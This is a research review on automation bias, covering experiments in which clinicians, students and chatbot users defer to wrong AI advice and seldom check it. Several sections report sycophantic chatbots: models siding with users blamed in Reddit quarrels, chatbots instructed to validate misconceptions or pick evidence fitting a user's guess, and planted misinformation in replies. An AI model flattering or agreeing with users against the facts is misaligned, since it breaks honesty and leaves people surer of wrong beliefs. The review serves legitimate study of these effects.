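Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that clinicians' deference is reportedly "strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal". If so, approval would be more dangerous than other machine advice. But Challen and colleagues did not test the claim. They cite Parasuraman and Manzey's review and name no study that compared normal with abnormal verdicts.

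The original may be a study by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, since it predates the review and deals with incorrect output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites the study as evidence that readers make omission errors with such software, meaning that they miss cancers it has left unmarked. But omission errors show only that a missing mark can mislead readers. To show that a "normal" verdict misleads them *more*, researchers have to compare it with a false alarm.

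The prescribing experiment allows a rough comparison between false alarms and missing warnings, and the result depends on the measure. False alarms had the larger effect on decisions. Students left out the safe drug 64.3% of the time when it triggered a false warning and 7.4% of the time when the system was off, a rise of 57 points. When the system failed to warn about an error, the share of errors students missed rose from 49.1% to 77.8%, or 29 points. (These figures include the interrupted scenarios.) The second rise could not have been as large as the first, because students already missed about half of the errors unaided.

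Missing warnings had a stronger effect on checking than false ones did. Students looked up 15.4% of the dangerous drugs that the system failed to flag, compared with 48.9% of the drugs that it wrongly flagged. The claim about "normal" verdicts therefore fits students' checking better than their decisions. Lyell and colleagues do not report how often students looked up the safe drugs with the system off, so it is unclear whether the false warnings increased checking or left it unchanged.

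The gap in checking may reflect the effort required rather than a bias. A warning concerns one drug and includes a reason, and in this system it also linked to the drug's entry, so it was easy to check. Checking whether the system had missed a problem meant going through all the other drugs. Similarly, a radiologist can examine a spot marked by the software in a few seconds, but must search the whole image to verify a "normal" label.

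None of this tests how people respond to an explicit statement that a patient is healthy. The students saw no message at all next to the dangerous drug, and people may respond differently to a written assurance that a drug is safe.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Studies of diagnosis seldom record whether doctors check for themselves. The scan is usually on the screen already, and researchers note only the final diagnosis. Most of these studies also have the AI propose a diagnosis, which the doctor then accepts or rejects.

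The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose results appear in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

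| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The least experienced lost 75% of the accuracy they had with right suggestions, compared with 45% for the most experienced, and their loss was also larger in percentage points.

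These results don't show whether experienced radiologists defer less, because everyone saw a suggestion with every mammogram and there is no record of how each group would have done alone. Suppose that, unaided, the very experienced would have rated 75% of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly, and the inexperienced 50%. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered both groups' accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and experience would have made no difference to deference. These unaided rates are invented, but the results don't rule them out.

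*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers each examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery. Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers each called 63.3% of these scans normal, and moderately experienced readers called 60.0% normal. With the false marks, the share fell to 23.3% for inexperienced readers and 46.7% for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

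Because the groups started at the same level, the later difference between them is better evidence that experience protects against false marks, but it is still very weak. Each percentage comes from 30 ratings, and with nine readers in three groups, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change the results. The AI's errors were also false alarms, which a reader can dismiss after looking at one spot. The study does not show whether the experienced readers would have found an aneurysm that the AI had missed.

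### When a changed diagnosis involves checking

A doctor who changes a diagnosis after seeing the AI's opinion may have deferred to it, or may have looked at the scan again and seen something new. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) tried to separate these by asking radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, why they had revised their readings of mammograms. Their changes of grade were split fairly evenly between cases where the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, cases where they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, and cases where the reason was something else or unclear.

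When residents changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. This looks more like acceptance without checking, because they didn't point to anything new in the image. But these are self-reports, which proved unreliable among the pilots.

Scoring rules can blur the distinction further. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This rule counts residents as biased even if they studied the image closely and would have made the same mistake alone. Comparing each resident's answers with and without the suggestion would mostly fix this, but it would still not show how carefully they had looked.

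### Training and false advice in wound care

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, tested a larger and more varied group of 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany, most of whom worked in hospitals. Participants judged whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, a softening of the skin at the wound's edge caused by moisture. They assessed six images alone and then six with an AI's recommendation. Three of the six recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned the participants that this could happen.

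The 90 people with certified training in wound care agreed with the three wrong recommendations 29.1% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the 120 without that training. An answer of "not sure" counted as half an agreement.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. The question had only two definite answers, so someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would have agreed with the false advice half the time. Much of the difference between the groups could be due to trained people recognising maceration better. Kücking and colleagues do not report how often each group was wrong without the AI, but they used each person's score on the first six images in a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

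In that analysis, people with certified training agreed with false advice 12.5 points less than people without it who had the same score on the first six images. People with higher scores also agreed less. Physicians agreed 9.1 points less than otherwise similar nurses, and women 7.9 points less than men. People who thought the system more useful agreed with its errors more often, and age made no difference.

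The 12.5 points are the best evidence here that training affects deference as well as skill, but they probably overstate the effect. Six images give only a rough measure of someone's ability. If two people both score four out of six, the one with a certificate is likely to be the better diagnostician, and the regression counts that unmeasured difference in skill as an effect of the certificate. People also chose whether to take the training, and those who did may be more careful in general. All the factors together explained about 24% of the variation in agreement, so most of what made some people more easily misled than others remains unknown.

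*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (2026), a follow-up by Kücking, Busch and colleagues, partly supplies the baseline. The study covers 1,338 decisions about wound images by 223 physicians and nurses. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, so false advice was worse than no advice in this task. The review also reports that correct advice raised the probability of a right answer tenfold. This presumably refers to the odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

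### Faulty advice from a language model

The decision aids described so far gave a warning, a mark or a short label. A language model can also generate an argument for its conclusion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident wording makes errors more persuasive, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the strongest recent trial of faulty language-model advice. It ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). A randomly assigned half received the model's original recommendations, and the other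 half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap in correct leading diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points.

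These averages understate the effect of a single bad recommendation because half of the altered group's cases had no planted error. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three untouched cases, their accuracy on the three faulty ones was about 29 points lower, or 37 points using the adjusted gap. Reading the advice was also optional. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, including a majority of each group, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

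The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show how doctors given flawed recommendations compared with doctors working alone. It also cannot show that the course was useless, because everyone took it and doctors without it might have done worse. Both main outcomes are scores for the diagnosis, so they do not measure whether doctors checked for themselves.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may make fewer diagnostic mistakes. That matters less here than it would in a test of the model itself, because the researchers added the errors themselves. Better models would change how often doctors see wrong recommendations, and perhaps how plausible those recommendations look. They might also make doctors less watchful for the remaining errors.

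### Conflicting evidence on experience

Incorrect automated advice also misled specialists other than the very experienced mammogram readers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes experiments on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable, and the effects extended to experts. Kücking and colleagues cite a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) by Bond and colleagues (2018), in which both experts and non-experts lost significant accuracy when the machine supplied a wrong diagnosis. They also cite it as evidence that experts were less susceptible, which is compatible with both groups losing accuracy.

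Studies disagree about how much protection experience gives. The protection was complete in the aneurysm study and partial on mammograms. In aviation, experience may even have increased errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1998) in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones, and they warn against generalizing from the mammogram results.

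Differences between the tasks could explain some of this. An expert can recognise that a false mark on an artery is a harmless variation. Grading a mammogram means choosing between neighbouring categories, and a wrong grade may seem defensible even to someone who knows the scale well. The experienced pilots may have spent years with automation that nearly always worked, and so learned to rely on it. Experience with a subject and experience with a dependable machine could have opposite effects, and a study that measures only years in the job cannot separate the two.

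None of these comparisons shows whether experts check more than non-experts. The prescribing experiment logged look-ups, but all its participants were students. Lyell and colleagues call for repeating it with experienced clinicians.

Such a repeat would need to measure more than the number of handbook entries opened, because a senior doctor who remembers that two drugs interact can check the prescription independently from memory. If senior doctors looked up fewer drugs than students did, they might have trusted the alerts more or needed the handbook less. Comparing each group's look-ups with the alerts on and off would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing beforehand which of the dangerous combinations each doctor already knew.

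## When the AI confirms a person's own answer

The life-support aid and the mammogram software proposed an answer first, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to confirm their own answer already has one. They have a reason to look again if the AI disagrees, but nothing prompts them to reconsider if it agrees. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice, a remedy sometimes proposed for automation bias, doesn't help if the AI then confirms their mistake.

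An AI's agreement is good evidence that a person's answer is right if the AI reached its own answer separately. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, they are right about 90% of the time. But many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users or flatter them, so their agreement is weak evidence.

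### Second thoughts after agreement

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, compared AI agreement with AI disagreement. Their 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and listened to an AI's recommendation. Then they chose and rated again. The researchers had scripted a recommendation for every diagnosis, so the software could agree or disagree with any choice. It agreed in four of the eight cases, selected at random.

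| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before and after | 4.46, then 5.42 | 4.42, then 4.34 |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Participants had nothing to look up, so they could check their answers only by thinking again. They took less than half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, which suggests that they did less rethinking. But settling on a new diagnosis also takes time, which could explain some of the difference. The AI also gave a recommendation in every case, so the 2.7 seconds people took after it agreed may be no faster than they would have been without one.

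Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gain after agreement. That isn't quite right, because many participants switched to the AI's diagnosis and then rated their confidence in the new answer. In the example with two possible answers, an unbiased person who starts out 70% confident would rise to 90% after agreement. After disagreement, they would switch to the AI's answer with 63% confidence, a much smaller change.

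The participants who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed provide better evidence of bias. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points on average, while agreement raised confidence by 0.96. But these participants may have had the best reasons for their choice.

None of the diagnoses counted as correct, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra confidence was misplaced. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, a task that experts can get wrong, first alone and then with an AI. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, when the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. Time pressure weakened this effect, although one might expect hurried people to rely on the AI more.

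### Wrong reassurance in a puzzle task

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, introduce the problem with a pharmacist who has to fill a bottle with drug X. A camera system then identifies the pills in the bottle. The pharmacist and the system can each be right or wrong, which gives five combinations:

| Pharmacist used | System sees | Effect |
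|---|---|---|
| X | X | Rightly confirms the bottle |
| X | Y | Raises a false alarm |
| Z | Z | Rightly objects |
| Z | Y | Objects, but misidentifies the pill |
| Z | X | Wrongly confirms the bottle |

To test these combinations, the researchers gave 35 students 60 puzzles each. Every puzzle had a picture of a three-dimensional object and five other pictures, one of which showed the same object rotated. Students had 15 seconds to choose a picture. An aid then displayed the object it recognised in the chosen picture, and students had ten seconds to press "I was right" or "I was wrong". They won or lost points for both the choice and the final judgement.

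Students made the worst final judgements when the aid wrongly confirmed a wrong answer. They correctly said that they had been wrong only 24.2% of the time, so they stood by about three-quarters of these mistakes. When the aid instead misidentified a wrong picture as some other object, their judgements were correct 62.7% of the time.

Kim and colleagues treat both cases as errors by the aid, but only one was misleading. If a system mistakes drug Z for drug Y, it misidentifies the pill, but its advice to empty the bottle is still correct. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong approval does harm compared with a warning, but not how much harm it does compared with no aid, because students never reviewed an answer alone. Even without an aid, someone who has just got a puzzle wrong may seldom notice the mistake.

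The study also leaves open whether students checked less. Checking would have meant comparing the pictures again, and nobody recorded where students looked. They decided faster after a wrong confirmation, in 3.3 seconds against 4.8, but they may have either skipped the comparison or looked again and made the same mistake. There were also few wrong confirmations. The aid was set to confirm the student's choice automatically in about six of the 60 puzzles, and the confirmation was wrong only if the student's choice was. Four students never received a wrong confirmation.

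Students' trust in the aid also fell most when it confirmed a wrong answer. They rated their trust after every puzzle, and the average drop was 7.0 points, compared with 0.8 when the aid misidentified a wrong picture but still objected. The abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* reports that false alarms about right answers caused the second-largest drop, and that trust fell further when the student's final answer was wrong. However, students saw the correct answer before each rating. A pharmacist might never learn that the system had confirmed the wrong pills, and would then have no reason to trust it less.

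### Chatbots that endorse what users did

People who don't find out that an AI's approval was wrong may even come to prefer the system that gave it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that endorse users' behaviour in personal conflicts. They first measured how often 11 language models do this. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected only posts where the forum had blamed the author, but the models sided with the author in 51% of cases on average.

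GPT-4o sorted the replies to open-ended requests for advice into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action, those that explicitly rejected it, and neutral ones. The endorsement rate was the share of non-neutral replies that endorsed the action. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues then varied whether replies endorsed people's actions, in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of four such posts and read a reply that either backed or blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

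Participants who received endorsement felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted the chatbot more, and in both experiments that presented all the replies as an AI's, they rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The students in the puzzle experiment had lost trust in an aid that wrongly confirmed their answers, but they had seen the correct answers.

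No group received a neutral reply, so the chatbot's criticism of some people may explain part of each difference. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral baseline hard to design.

In one of the experiments, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but endorsement shifted their view of the conflict by about the same amount in both groups. Approval may therefore make people surer of themselves whether it comes from a person or an AI. The experiments did not record whether participants checked for themselves, which in a quarrel might mean asking the other person for their side.

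### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

People who feel sure have less reason to look for evidence against their view. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason published the classic test of whether people look for such evidence. Participants learned that 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, and proposed other sequences to find out what it was. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" would typically test sequences that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12, and rarely one that broke it. The real rule was any increasing numbers, so the sequences that fit the guess also fit the rule and didn't show that the guess was wrong.

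Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, let a chatbot choose the sequences. Their rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, 557 participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100, with a new sequence from the chatbot between rounds. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, and its instructions differed between groups:

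| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm participants' guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still failed to find it, but they became far less sure of their guesses.

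A sequence that fits a person's guess looks like strong evidence because it is unlikely to occur by chance. Only about one in 2,600 random triples of even numbers up to 100 goes up in steps of two. Someone who suspects that pattern and then sees 8-10-12 has good reason to be more confident, provided that the chatbot picked the numbers without regard to the guess. If it picked them to match, they are no evidence that the guess is right.

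Batista and Griffiths make the same point with Bayes' rule. Suppose a person gives each possible rule *h* a probability *p*(*h*), and tells the chatbot a guess *h*\* drawn from those probabilities. After seeing a sequence *d*, the person's new probability for each rule is proportional to

*p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*).

If the sequences come from the true process, and the true rule is among the possibilities, a person who keeps updating on them moves towards that rule. If the chatbot instead draws them from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the average probabilities across many people do not change, but each person grows surer of their own guess. This person has no confirmation bias, and their only mistake is to assume that the sequences are independent of what they told the chatbot.

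The experiment supports the prediction about confidence better than the one about discovery. The gap between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be due to chance. Contradicting a guess may not help much, since a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out steps of two but still fits "even numbers in equal steps". The confidence figures are also flawed, because 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group that saw confirming sequences.

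The experiment shows that a system that approves a person's answer can mislead them even with evidence that is all true. A chatbot could do the same by picking test inputs that suit a user's belief about their code. The experiment does not show that confirmation made participants search less, because they could not propose sequences of their own.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two badly built prediction models, one with a chatbot that validated their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The students could see for themselves whether a change had helped, because their code included a function that displayed each model's scores. On average, they achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot. With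 the agreeable one they achieved 4.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, and 71% of the students noticed no difference between the two chatbots.

The agreeable chatbot also gave less accurate answers to questions that contained mistakes, so approval was only part of the problem. The corrective chatbot was given the students' misconceptions, which another model had identified by comparing their ideas with the solutions. Ordinary chatbots don't usually have this information, so the gap between them would probably be smaller. Because all the participants were novices, the experiment cannot show whether experts would have made better use of the scores.

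### Knowing about AI and knowing the subject

A machine-learning engineer who looks at a mammogram knows about AI but not about breast cancer, and a radiologist may be the reverse. Knowledge of the subject should make a person's check more likely to find a fault, while knowledge of AI should help them judge how much to trust the AI's approval.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured something close to both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, an AI or a human analyst gave an opinion after participants answered, and they could then switch their answer. They switched 23% of the time.

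That figure covers both advice that agreed with the participant's first answer and advice that contradicted it. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. If half of it was right, about half would have contradicted participants, regardless of their skill. And if hardly anyone switched when the advice agreed with them, as in the self-diagnosis experiment, nearly half must have switched when it contradicted them.

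Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on a single index of their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After adjusting for other factors, they found that people at the bottom of the index switched answers 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% at the top. They conclude that people who know least about AI are slightly averse to it, and that those who know a little rely on it too much.

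This counts against the idea that people defer more the less they know. The differences are small, though, and few people were near the top of the index, with only 25 participants answering both knowledge questions perfectly. "Averse" may also be the wrong word for people who ignored the advice. It was right half the time on questions with two answers, which is no better than guessing, so they lost nothing by ignoring it, although they had no way of knowing that. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, familiarity with AI did not protect people from the effects of endorsement either.

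The closest measure of subject knowledge is performance in the practice rounds. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect scores switched 18% of the time. But the average score was 2.65 out of five, compared with 2.5 for guessing, and scores varied only slightly more than they would by luck alone. A perfect score was therefore weak evidence of skill, but it gave participants reason to think they were good at the task. Horowitz and Kahn use the scores to measure self-confidence, and on that reading people deferred less to the AI when they believed they could do without it. A non-expert with unwarranted confidence might then resist an AI that disagrees with them, but still see no reason to check when it agrees.

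## Whether people check chatbot answers

Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question gets an answer and an implicit recommendation to accept it. The answer often comes with links to web pages, so checking it may take only a click. Researchers have asked people how often they check and have also recorded what they open, and the two methods give very different impressions of how common checking is.

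### What people say they do

In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of roughly 1,000 respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time. Thirty-nine said they never did, and 14 said they always did. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume an answer is accurate until something proves it wrong.

The 94.7% is a share of people, not of answers. If each of those people checked only one answer in 20, 95% of the answers they received would go unchecked.

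Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*. Of these users, 84.6% said they cross-checked answers against outside sources, most often Google. The survey also covered problems with AI tools, so it can be used to test whether people who have more problems check more.

Whether people check seems to depend on the kind of trouble they've had. Among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% said they checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. Complaints about language and culture, or about writing prompts, made no significant difference. People with slow or weak internet connections were slightly less likely to say they checked (80.7% against 87.2%). That gap could be due to chance, or it could be because a poor connection makes it harder to look things up.

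People who reported more kinds of trouble also named more sources they used for checking, from an average of 1.48 for one kind to 1.95 for three. The link is weak (rank correlation 0.147), and it is unclear which causes which. People may check more because they have run into errors, but people who check also find more errors to report. Everyone in this part of the analysis had reported some trouble, and most respondents were young and highly educated.

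### Clicks on a chatbot's references

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded what people did with the references in chatbot answers. They asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, then study each answer and judge its accuracy. The instructions did not mention the references.

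The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. Ouyang and Narechania had rated the accuracy of each system's references on a four-point scale. Qwen's references averaged 2.27, compared with 3.25 for ChatGPT's.

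These rates are low for people whose task was to judge accuracy, but the study had only 12 participants, and they used chatbots from mid-2025. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether the rates are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so clicking on 12% of references would mean opening about one per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. Clicking on a reference in only 12% of answers would be much less checking.

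The satisfaction scores do not show that students believed false answers. A system can give a correct answer with a bad reference, and a student who never opens the reference has no reason to give the system a lower score. Some students may also have known already why leaves change colour.

Opening a reference cited by a chatbot is only a partly independent check because the chatbot chose the page, even though other people wrote it. Reading the page can show that the chatbot misreported it, but not that better sources contradict it.

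### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record visits to any website, not only the ones a chatbot had linked to. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running GPT-4.1, and each participant saw three correct and three incorrect answers. A button below the answer opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use other websites or chatbots.

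Eighty-two people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool on every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 opened one on some questions but not others. A few of the 63 consulted another AI system, which leaves about 55 people (28%) who opened nothing outside the experiment's own chatbot.

On any one question, a little over 60% of participants opened something to check the answer. Counting only clicks on the chatbot's reference links would miss much of this checking, because people who ignore those links may still run their own searches. The links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited.

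The experiment probably overstates everyday checking, though. The search button made checking easy, and participants earned a little extra for accuracy. They also knew the extension was logging their visits, and most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install it. A visit could be very brief, and the search results page itself counted as one. On a typical question, the median participant opened just one non-AI page.

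At the end, participants described in their own words how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only 33 said they always checked, although at least 82 had opened an outside page every time. The question didn't ask how often they checked, so this isn't a strict test of their honesty or memory, but it suggests that self-reports can understate checking as well as overstate it.

### What predicted checking, and whether it helped

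Yazan and colleagues found that trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is not an independent check. Participants were more likely to open a non-AI page when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Knowledge of AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did not predict checking.

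Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. By then the chatbot had been wrong on half of the questions, and people who looked things up had the best chance of noticing. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, and low trust may also have led people to check.

Participants were no more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. People who opened more ordinary websites agreed with wrong answers about as often as people who opened fewer. In the formula 1 − *q* × *d*, the checking rate *q* was fairly high, but the detection rate *d* seems to have been close to zero.

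The questions help explain why. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of them to exploit conflicts between sources, and for each one they chose the wrong answer that appeared most often in search results. On the question about plants, the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia list ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer. A quick search could easily have seemed to confirm the wrong answer. Checking should work better on questions where most websites are right.

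People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting several tools as a strategy. However, individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI pages than usual, so the people who seek out a second AI may just be better at this kind of task. When the first chatbot was wrong, consulting other AI tools was not significantly linked to getting the right answer.

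The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and half had a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues attribute the increase to a subconscious nudge when people are uncertain.

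The warm tone also raised the odds of agreeing with right answers, by almost as much as it did for wrong answers, though this effect fell just short of statistical significance. With all answers combined, the effect was smaller and not significant. If the effect is real, a friendly tone probably makes people more likely to agree in general, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The study provides little evidence about expertise. Average familiarity with the topics was only about 2 on a seven-point scale, so few participants were experts. People who felt more familiar with a topic agreed with wrong answers more often, which might mean that knowing a little about a topic makes people more likely to agree with them. But participants rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, which may have made the topic seem more familiar.

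### From doubt to checking to reliance

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the same site. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) discuss the case in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on AI advisors that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public.

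Studies often fail to distinguish between skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verification means comparing it with another source, and reliance means letting it affect a decision. An airline customer who gets a wrong answer about fares might never doubt it, might doubt it but be too busy to check, might check but miss the right page, or might find the right page and still believe the chatbot.

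Customers can also reject an answer without checking it, perhaps because they dislike chatbots, or check every answer out of caution without doubting any in particular.

None of the 18 studies in the review followed people from doubt through checking to a decision. All 18 examined reliance, six also examined verification, and two others also examined skepticism. Few of the studies involved an organisation's own advisor.

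Some studies show that people may doubt an AI and still accept its false claims. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of the AI's specific false claims. Liu and colleagues (2026) planted misinformation in a language model's replies and logged how 77 people worked with them. Some of those who relied heavily on the model hesitated over the false material and then accepted it.

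An organisation's name could also act as approval of its chatbot's answers. Blanchard and colleagues argue that when a company promotes its chatbot as reliable or already vetted, it encourages customers to treat the answers as checked. This is plausible, since people reasonably expect an airline, for example, to know its own rules. But it is untested, and the review concludes that researchers have not yet established whether such advisors make people less careful than ordinary search or other non-AI sources do.

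### Why a low click rate is not yet a fall

The students who judged chatbot answers and the people who answered six questions all saw an answer from an AI, so it is impossible to know how much they would have checked without one. People seldom follow up the sources in a newspaper or an encyclopedia either.

Experiments that vary how an answer looks have the same gap. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with a chatbot's answers, links and a search tool. People who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the chatbot's reasoning did less outside checking than people who saw the answer without scores. The experiment shows that presentation affects checking, but because both groups had the AI's answer, it doesn't show whether having that answer reduces checking.

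Yazan and colleagues cite two experiments that compared people with and without an AI. In one, by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), people who had AI answers to medical questions reported checking other sources less and got fewer questions right than people with no AI. In the other, by Kaiser and colleagues (2025), people who used ChatGPT for a search task visited fewer outside websites than people who used Google, and did no worse at the task.

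### Web searches with and without an AI summary

Google shows summaries called AI Overviews on many search results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages with one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview (26% against 16%).

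The gap in clicks remained after adjustment for query length and form and for differences between people. But overviews appear more often for some queries than others, and a question with a short factual answer may need no click even without an overview. Chapekis and colleagues also retrieved the results pages in April, after the browsing, so some people may have seen a different page from the one analyzed.

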